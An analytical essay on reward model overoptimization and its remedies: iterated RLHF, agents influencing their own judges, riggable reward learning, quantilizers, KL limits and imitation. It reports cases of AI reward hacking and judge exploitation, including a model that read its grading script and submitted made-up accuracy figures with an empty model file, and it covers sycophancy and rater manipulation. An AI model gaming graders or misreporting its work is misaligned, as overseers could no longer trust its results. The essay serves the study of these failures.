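*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. Each round collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the agent's gold score fell below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. In the fourth, it stayed positive at that divergence even when the reward model learned only from the newest comparisons, so having more data does not alone explain the improvement. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization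 remained.

The most reliable method restarted the agent from its original weights in every round. Agents that continued from their latest weights had trouble recovering from earlier overoptimization, and in one version the average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds. Restarting also means that the distances don't accumulate across rounds, so the experiment supports repeated retraining but doesn't confirm the formula.

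*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) measured how many fewer comparisons an agent needs when its reward model is updated during training instead of fixed. The agent had 9 billion parameters, and a larger reward model simulated the human rater. The best method updated the agent and its reward model after every 64 comparisons, and it needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match an agent trained against a fixed reward model that had learned from 200,000. That method also picked, from 16 responses, the two whose comparison its ensemble was most uncertain about, so frequent retraining explains only part of the reduction. Earlier versions of continuous updating collapsed after some number of batches, but adding a small positive constant to each training signal prevented this.

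In both studies, a fixed model supplied the fresh judgments, so no agent could change how the rater judged. The same model measured final quality, so the results would not reveal any flaw in its judgment.

### How the agent regains a path to its judge

Freezing a human model prevents the agent's behavior from changing the judge. Retraining the model on fresh judgments lets the agent influence it again, because people compare outputs the agent wrote and the next model is trained on those comparisons. This can go wrong even if the people making the comparisons don't change their minds.

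To demonstrate the problem, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer prompts containing the words "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned AI or a poor answer that didn't, about equally often. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the best and worst answers to each prompt.

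When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But in 41.2% of the training pairs, only the preferred answer contained the word, while in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. A survey of people gave similar figures, 36.1% and 1.3%. A comparison records which answer won but not why, so the reward model learned to favor the word itself. When two answers had similar content, it scored the one with the word higher 76.9% of the time.

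The table shows how often answers mentioned AI before and after optimization.

| Agent and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Built agent, reinforcement learning or DPO | 19% | 100% |
| Built agent, best-of-16 | 20% | 60% |
| Agent whose answers with the word were only slightly better, best-of-16 | 11% | 33% |
| Ordinary Qwen agent, reinforcement learning | 10% | 21% |
| Ordinary Llama agent, reinforcement learning | 11% | 15% |

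The two ordinary agents give the clearest evidence of influence through the training data. Their good answers were no more likely than their other answers to mention AI, so they could have picked up the habit only from a reward model trained on the built agent's answers. The effect on them was much smaller than on the built agent. Part of the built agent's increase occurred because its good answers usually contained the word "AI", so even four outside reward models that slightly penalized the word selected more answers containing it. Nine other biases also grew under best-of-n, including sexist claims, promotion of Tesla and talk of self-preservation.

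Hahm and colleagues repeated the retraining cycle five times. In the first three rounds, the word spread quickly to nearly every answer. After that, almost all new comparisons were between two answers that both contained it, so the data linked the word less strongly to winning. In the fifth round, the word spread much more slowly, but answer quality also improved more slowly. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features kept the word to at most 59% and 67% of answers, and agents trained on them beat the original agent in at most 64% and 70% of comparisons. A third design let the word reach every answer, but its agent won over 90% of comparisons.

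In the earlier notation, the preference for the word is model error, since the raters didn't share it. A new human rater could expose this error by comparing answers that differ only in that word, but someone would first have to suspect the word. Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between the word and quality, and leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training.

### When a learning process cannot be influenced

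Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn what to value while already pursuing it. Let h be the history of the agent's actions and observations, μ a possible environment and R a possible reward function. The learning process is uninfluenceable if

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ)·P(μ | h)

with the sum running over all environments. In other words, facts about the environment settle the right reward function, and the agent's actions can only help it find out which environment it is in.

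Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker, which is worth 10 points, or a doctor, which is worth 1. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either of them just reveals the answer. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the child can choose the career by choosing the parent. They call such a process riggable, because the agent's behavior changes what it should expect to learn. The child would ask the mother even if asking her lost a point under either career, since 9 is still more than 1.

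A learning process that an agent can rig can also lead it to avoid learning. In a small grid world, both parents were certain to answer "doctor", but the agent gave banker and doctor equal odds until it asked. It avoided both parents and went straight for the banker's money. The agent valued this at 4.9 points, but by the doctor's standard it was worth −0.1, when the agent could have scored 0.9.

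Keeping the expected outcome fixed doesn't stop an agent from manipulating its reward. Suppose a coin flip decides which color an agent plays at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that color wins. Before the flip, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if the other color wins instead. Each color still has a 50% chance of being the one whose win is rewarded, but the agent can now earn the reward by losing, which is much easier.

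Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by having the agent learn what it would have been told under some fixed default behavior. In their example, someone writes instructions about a reward function and puts them in an envelope. The agent can influence instructions that will be written in an hour, but not those written an hour ago or those that would have been written if nobody had turned the agent on. A frozen human model is like the instructions written an hour ago. Asking people who have never met the agent is a practical substitute for the instructions that would have been written if it had never been turned on.

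But fixed opinions are not enough, because the model must also learn correctly from them. If a learner updated its beliefs correctly, the outputs it saw might affect how fast it learned, but the agent could not use them to push its expected conclusion in a chosen direction. The reward model in *Alignment Tampering* did not meet this condition, because it assigned reward to the word even though its comparisons could not separate the word from the quality.

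The agents in this theory plan across the whole learning process. Ordinary training scores each output with the current human model, so the agent gets no direct reward for shaping the next model. The built agent's bias grew without any such planning. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so protecting it from influence requires settling a great deal in advance.

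### Training a simulator where an agent would exploit it

Designers can also choose which outputs to ask about by searching for the model's worst errors. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, do this for simulators of physical environments. A simulator usually learns to make accurate predictions on average, but an agent trained in it may spend most of its time in the few places where the predictions are wrong. Dann and colleagues instead look for the simulator M̂ that minimizes

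max |V(π, M) − V(π, M̂)|

where M is the real environment, V is the total reward that a policy π earns, and the maximum is over all policies of interest. This is a game between the simulator and a policy that looks for its largest error.

In practice, a third network, the critic, estimates how far each of the simulator's predictions is from what really happens. A policy then earns reward for reaching situations where the critic estimates large errors. The researchers collect real data there, retrain the simulator and repeat. They prove that the largest gap in value is at most a constant times κ·(e + c), where e is the simulator's remaining average error, c is the critic's error, and no policy visits any situation more than κ times as often as it appears in the training data. If a situation makes up 0.1% of the data and some policy spends half its time there, κ is at least 500, so even a small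 average error guarantees little. If the data leave out a situation that some policy reaches, there is no guarantee.

On five control tasks, the method reduced prediction error in the difficult regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary training. On the pendulum task, however, average error rose by more than a third because the simulator became less accurate in easy regions. In another test, agents trained only in the learned simulators came close to the best possible performance on four tasks, while agents trained in ordinary simulators failed on three of them.

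Dann and colleagues argue that the same game describes learning from human feedback, with the person's intent as the real environment and the reward model as the simulator. The agent finds outputs that the reward model overrates, a person corrects the scores, and the reward model learns from the corrections. This is essentially repeated retraining, but the paper reports no experiments with people or language models.

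People are harder to model this way, partly because they change. A pendulum simulator's error can be measured as soon as the pendulum moves, but a human model's error is unknown until someone gives a verdict. The four simulators learned from a million steps in the target environment, which was a physics program, and a million human verdicts would cost far more. A policy that looks for the largest errors in a simulated user also has to try its tactics on real users, and some of those tactics may manipulate them.

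### Whom to ask, and how often

If designers retrain on the agent's own users, the model learns to predict H1, the verdict of people the agent has influenced. Its total error is then

V − M = (V − H0) + (H0 − H1) + (H1 − M)

Retraining shrinks only the last term and brings back the influence shift that freezing had removed. In the four-option example, an uninfluenced person rated slow persuasion 3 and an influenced one rated it 9. A model retrained on users' ratings would learn the 9, and the next round of training would reward persuasion.

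| | Never retrain | Retrain on people the agent never meets | Retrain on its own users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error on new outputs | Remains | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Influence shift | Stays out | Stays out | Returns through the verdicts |
| Agent's outputs shape the training data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed human flaw | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Genuine changes in people's views | Missed | Followed | Mixed with the agent's influence |
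| Cost of verdicts | None | High | Low |

A frozen model can also go out of date. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, study this problem for businesses that plan with a simulator of demand. They prove that if nothing has changed since the simulator was fitted, no way of collecting more data can beat following the simulator. If something has changed, the data from current decisions may not reveal it. For example, a store that sells out doesn't learn whether customers would have bought more. Similarly, designers who collect verdicts only on what the agent now writes won't learn that people have come to like something it stopped writing.

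Parikh and colleagues compare continual exploration with a limited experiment, which tries other actions at random on a sample of stores for a set period. They favor the experiment when mistakes are expensive and the system may not have changed. Designers of a human model could similarly show a random sample of outputs, including some that the current agent would not choose, to people who have never interacted with the agent. The added outputs would also weaken accidental correlations between a bias and quality, provided they don't share those correlations.

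People who don't use the agent become harder to find as more of the public adopts it, and they know less than users about some things, such as whether the agent's advice worked or a booking went through. Designers could ask users for these facts and leave the judging to non-users, although an agent that has misled its users may have misled them about the facts too.

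## Imitating the modeled human instead of seeking its approval

With the remedies discussed so far, the agent still searches for outputs that a judge will score highly. But a model of a person can also predict what that person would do, and the agent can then do it without predicting how the person would rate it. The model is imperfect in both uses, but its mistakes have very different effects.

### The same mistakes at different rates

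An imitator draws its outputs from the model's prediction of what the person would produce, so it makes each mistake about as often as the model predicts the person would. A maximizer instead chooses the output with the highest predicted rating. If a mistake raises that rating, the maximizer will make it whenever its search finds it, even if the person rarely would.

Suppose a model of a report writer predicts an honest report 89.99% of the time, a flattering one 10% of the time and a meaningless string 0.01% of the time. As in the earlier example, the model of the human judge rates them 6, 8 and 9, and their true values are 6, 3 and 0.

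| | Imitator | Best-of-16 | Maximizer over all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 89.99% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Flattering report | 10% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Meaningless string | 0.01% | 0.16% | 100% |
| Average true value | 5.7 | 3.6 | 0 |

Developers usually train an imitator on records of what people did and score it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to each recorded action. No judge rates the imitator's own outputs, so it has none to exploit. However, this training barely discourages the imitator from giving a small probability to something the person would never do. Giving such an action a probability of 1 in 10,000 lowers its score by only about 0.0001 nats. That matters little if the agent just imitates, but a maximizer that starts from the imitator may take that action every time.

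Designers can also test an imitator on ordinary samples, because its later outputs will come from the same distribution. A maximizer is harder to test. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a judge that overrates a set of bad outputs, where each human label corrects the judge on only one output. Suppose 1,000 bad outputs together make up 1% of what the starting model produces. The paper's theorem implies that even 180,000 labels on ordinary samples would probably miss enough of the bad outputs for a strong optimizer to produce little else. About 20,000 would probably be enough to prevent this if designers drew the samples from a distribution that gives more weight to outputs optimization might favor. In experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, correcting the judge with labels from such a distribution reduced exploitation, while labels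 on ordinary samples did not.

### Evidence from trained models

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* follows the same mistakes through both kinds of training. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gave answers that fool the judge, such as a lone opening brace or just the words "Thought process:", in only 19 of 174,760 responses to math problems. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model to imitate sets of 2,000 answers in which each of 14 such patterns made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. Patterns that were more common in the data were more common in the copies' answers.

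Next, the researchers trained these copies by reinforcement learning against frozen language-model judges. In 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, at least one pattern of wrong answer that the judge accepted rose in frequency by at least 5 percentage points. The first pattern to rise was always the one with the highest product of the starting model's rate of producing it and the judge's rate of accepting it. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first pattern in only six of the 12 runs. No pattern rose in the runs on easy problems, where an accepted exploit has less advantage over other answers, or in control runs without planted patterns. Starting from an imitator that rarely errs can therefore protect a short training run from these exploits.

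*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two models that share their architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitating example answers, exploited the grading of multi-step computer tasks in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. In one task, R1-Zero was supposed to train a model. It read the script that would check its work, which never loaded the model, and then submitted made-up accuracy figures and an empty model file.

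The comparison is only suggestive because the two training pipelines differed in other ways, the samples were small, and programs rather than models of people did the grading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an exploit rate of 0%, and developers commonly use reinforcement learning on commercial models like it too, so training on rewards does not inevitably lead to frequent exploitation.

### Limiting how much more likely a mistake becomes

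Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a compromise between imitation and maximization called a quantilizer. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), explains the idea. The agent starts from a base distribution of actions, such as a prediction of what a person would do. It ranks the actions by expected utility and chooses at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer.

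Let b(y) be the base's probability of output y, p(y) the quantilizer's, and c(y) the harm that y does, which is never negative. Discarding the lower-ranked outputs makes each remaining one at most 1/q times as likely, so p(y) ≤ b(y)/q. Multiplying by the harm and adding up over all outputs gives

Σ p(y)·c(y) ≤ (1/q)·Σ b(y)·c(y)

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore has at most ten times the expected harm of its base distribution. This bound holds whatever errors the judge makes, even if an adversary chose them, so designers do not need to know where the judge is wrong.

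Best-of-n has a similar limit. It can return only outputs it has drawn, so the chance that it returns y is at most n·b(y), where b(y) is the base model's probability of producing y. If 1 in 10,000 of the base model's outputs is harmful, best-of-16 returns a harmful one at most 16 times in 10,000. But the limit grows with n, reaching 16% at n = 1,600.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, remove this dependence by drawing N outputs and returning a random one from the best N/M. With N = 1,600 and M = 16, the agent returns one of the best 100, and the chance of harm stays at or below 0.16%. This is in effect a quantilizer with q = 1/M. They measure performance by how often an output beats one from the base, and prove that the method's shortfall from any comparison agent is at most a constant times

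M·ε + E + 1/N

Here ε is how often the judge misranks two ordinary outputs, and E measures how much of the comparison agent's behavior an agent cannot reproduce if it can make outputs at most M times as likely. Raising M makes more good outputs reachable but also multiplies the judge's errors, while raising N only helps. Ordinary best-of-n, with n chosen well, is also provably close to optimal by this measure. But the measure counts a disaster as one lost comparison, so this result does not show which method is best when a few outputs do enormous harm.

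The limit also offers little protection from common mistakes. In the report example, the base flatters 10% of the time, and 16 times that is more than 100%, so the limit allows best-of-16 to flatter almost all the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimization increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the base's high-scoring answers. As a remedy, the paper derives the agent that stays closest to the optimized one while being no more sycophantic than the base, which would hold flattery at 10% in the example. However, designers need a way to recognize sycophancy to apply this remedy, which they don't need for a quantilizer's limit.

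MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and depend heavily on the choice of base distribution. If an agent chooses from the top tenth of actions at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become 10^10 times as likely as under the base distribution. Designers can avoid this by ranking whole sequences and choosing once from the top tenth, but then the judge must be able to evaluate a whole sequence.

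### Why a limit on average divergence is weaker

A KL penalty or budget also keeps an agent near its base, but it limits an average over outputs, not how much more likely any one output can become. The table compares three limits, each set at the level best-of-16 reaches. The base again does harm once in 10,000 outputs.

| What the designers limit | Level reached by best-of-16 | Highest possible rate of harm |
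|---|---|---|
| The ratio p(y)/b(y) for every output | 16 | 0.16% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 7.26 | 2.7% |
| KL divergence | 1.84 nats | 26% |

An agent that does harm 26% of the time makes the harmful outputs 2,600 times as likely as they are under the base. The logarithm of 2,600 is only about 7.9, and it counts toward the average log ratio only the 26% of the time that the agent does harm. Chi-squared divergence is the average of (p(y)/b(y) − 1)² over the base's outputs, and the Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of one plus that average. Both penalize large ratios much more heavily than the average log ratio does.

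*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence to prevent overoptimization. Sriraman and Block prove that a chi-squared version of best-of-n can do much worse than their top-fraction method when the goal is to win comparisons.

### When the base is only a model of a person

All these limits compare the agent with its base. If the base is an imitator, the agent can stay close to it and still be far from the person it imitates. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) give a proof in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Suppose a person never takes some action, an imitator takes it once in 10,000 times, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. The agent's KL divergence from the imitator is 0, and the person's divergence from the imitator is only about 0.0001 nats. But the agent's divergence from the person is infinite, because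 the agent sometimes takes an action the person never takes.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every program that could explain a person's behavior and favors shorter ones. For each program, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, then pursues reward. Both fit the past data equally well. If the longer program needs Δ extra bits, then once the event happens, the imitator gives reward-seeking behavior at least a 2^−Δ share of its probability. The agent can then switch to that behavior and keep its total KL divergence from the imitator to at most Δ bits, however long it continues.

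More human data helps very little. Some simple events no longer count as yet to happen once the data includes them, but the simplest event yet to happen becomes more complex extremely slowly as data is added, and the safe KL budget grows no faster.

The ideal imitator is impossible to build, so Cohen and colleagues tested a similar situation with an ordinary language model, Mixtral, playing both a teacher and a student. They rewarded the teacher when a small sentiment model rated the student's replies as positive, and limited the teacher's KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then often said nothing too, and its empty replies received a neutral score of 0.5. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies.

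The teacher used most of its divergence budget to start this pattern, and continuing it then took little more. The pattern was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget, even though their average divergence per token was smaller. GPT-3.5-turbo chose the original model's conversations over the 10-nat teachers' 84.7% of the time and over the 20-nat teachers' 88.7% of the time.

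With a 10-nat budget, an agent can always follow a pattern that its base follows in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep responding to a student with silence. The imitator therefore probably overestimated how likely such simple behavior was, and training exploited the mistake. This is weaker evidence than the theorem might suggest, because silence was not a sophisticated plan and no unprecedented event triggered it.

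Their remedy builds on an imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which considers several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 20%, 10% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. These minimums can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person for help. If one of the models is accurate, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the person would. Limiting the agent's KL divergence from this imitator then also limits its divergence from the person.

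This protects against things the person would never do, but a KL budget still lets the agent turn the person's rare mistakes into common ones. Capping each action's probability at 1/q times its probability under this cautious imitator would also limit those mistakes to 1/q times the person's own rate. But nobody has a practical version of the imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with an ensemble, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe could occur, because the ensemble may leave out an important possibility.

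### Judging actions one at a time

Paul Christiano's *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, argues for a limited kind of maximization. An approval-directed agent predicts how highly an overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. An action's eventual consequences affect the agent's choice only insofar as the overseer would take them into account. The coding agent in the energy-grid example might loosen safety thresholds to reduce recorded outages, but an approval-directed agent would do this only if it predicted that the overseer would approve.

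Christiano expects mistakes to be milder under this design. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent will do careless work, whereas an agent given a slightly wrong goal may hide the problem and pursue that goal effectively. The agent's ability and the overseer's both limit its success, because an action has to look good to each of them. The overseer can be hypothetical, with more time, computing power and assistants than a real person has.

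The agent's choice still depends on the rating scale. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing but believes that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives. If the overseer instead gives −1,000 for driving onto a collapsing bridge and 0.9 for an unnecessary detour, driving has an expected rating of about −9, so the agent takes the detour.

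An agent that maximizes predicted approval can still exploit mistakes in either the overseer's judgment or its own prediction of that judgment. Turner and Baker's objection to agents that aim at a grade applies here if the agent searches over enough actions. The protection this design gives therefore depends on what counts as an action. An agent choosing among all possible essays has far more room to find a strange exploit than one choosing among 50 buttons.

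Christiano replies that the agent's internal decisions should be approval-directed too. The overseer would not approve of a search for actions they would misunderstand, so the agent would not carry one out. This would address the cause of the exploitation, but it may not be possible to build a capable agent without goal-directed parts. Christiano lists this as probably the most important question for further research. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* also suggests training the agent to explain its actions in as much detail as anyone asks for, thoroughly checking a random sample of the explanations, and severely penalizing deceptive ones. This works only if the checkers can recognize a deceptive explanation.

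### The case for copying people, and its limits

An imitator avoids ratings altogether. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano grants that a perfect copycat has a simple and powerful safety property: it will not devise a scheme to take over the world unless its user would. Cohen and Hutter argue similarly in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did, so an advanced imitator that gained such control and accepted extinction would be a very poor imitation.

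One objection is that predicting people well may require a subsystem that decides what to pay attention to. If this subsystem aims to predict accurately, it might seek control of the world to make its predictions come true. Cohen and Hutter reply that the subsystem's choices have only ever affected the computation it is part of. A model in which those choices affect nothing else is simpler and fits its experience equally well, so the subsystem would have no reason to try to influence the outside world. They offer this as a plausibility argument, not as a proof that such a subsystem could never arise.

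An imitator also copies human weaknesses. If the person sometimes flatters, the imitator will too. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* worries that people, and so their imitations, may be unsafe in extreme or unusual circumstances. The imitator has no incentive to show these weaknesses more often than the person does, but if many people use it, even a rare weakness can cause harm many times.

The other limit of imitation is ability. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that there is no reason to expect pure imitation to exceed the people it learned from. It suggests asking a predictive model what people would do under other conditions, including people more capable than any in its data. This raises the limit only to what some conceivable human could do. Cohen and Hutter likewise say the main advantage of their pessimistic agent over an imitator is that it could do much better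 than the mentor, though their arguments for this are mostly informal.

*Against mimicry* raises a different problem, which appears when the imitator is worse than the person at part of a task. Suppose a person stacks some blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the person does. If the robot knocks them over every time, its KL divergence from the person is about 3 nats. If it stacks them slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the person never does that. A robot that minimizes this divergence would therefore knock the blocks over every time, although the person wants it to stack them slowly.

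### Imitation by fooling a discriminator

Christiano's response in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* is to have the person perform the task in a way the agent can copy. A third party, the discriminator, tries to tell the person's work from the agent's. The agent earns reward by passing as the person, while the person tries to pass as the agent but must still complete the task. In the block example, the person would learn to stack slowly. The method works only if both can do the task in the same way, so it would fail if the person could only walk and the agent could only crawl.

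The discriminator is also a model that an agent can exploit. If designers froze it, the agent could search for outputs that the discriminator misclassifies as human, just as it could search for outputs that a reward model overrates. In Christiano's scheme, the discriminator keeps learning, and the agent isn't rewarded for what its outputs achieve in the world. A discriminator that recognized a catastrophic action could also treat it as evidence that the agent, rather than the person, produced the output. These protections work only if the discriminator keeps up with the agent. Training an imitator to predict recorded actions avoids this contest between agent and discriminator but leaves the block-stacking problem.

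### Imitating a person with more help

Designers can raise the limit on ability by having the system imitate a person who has more time, several copies of themselves, or AI assistants. *Against mimicry* suggests using one AI system to help a person produce examples for training the next. The new system can then help the person with harder tasks, and the cycle can repeat. But the block-stacking problem becomes more serious, because the person and AI together may do things that the system imitating them cannot.

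The team may also bring back the search that imitation was meant to avoid. Suppose in each round the team repeatedly draws 16 outputs from the latest imitator, keeps the one a fixed judge scores highest, and trains the next imitator on the outputs it kept. If each imitator perfectly matches the distribution of its training data, three rounds are equivalent to picking the best of 4,096 outputs from the first imitator. A string that the judge scores above everything else would rise from 1 in 10,000 outputs to about 34%, even though every imitator only copied what it was shown. Extra time or copies need not have this effect if the team uses them to check facts or divide up the work, but a team that uses them to compare thousands of plans is optimizing against its own judgment.

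Supporters of amplification accept that it can remove only the weaknesses that come from the person, and that each new imitator can introduce its own errors.
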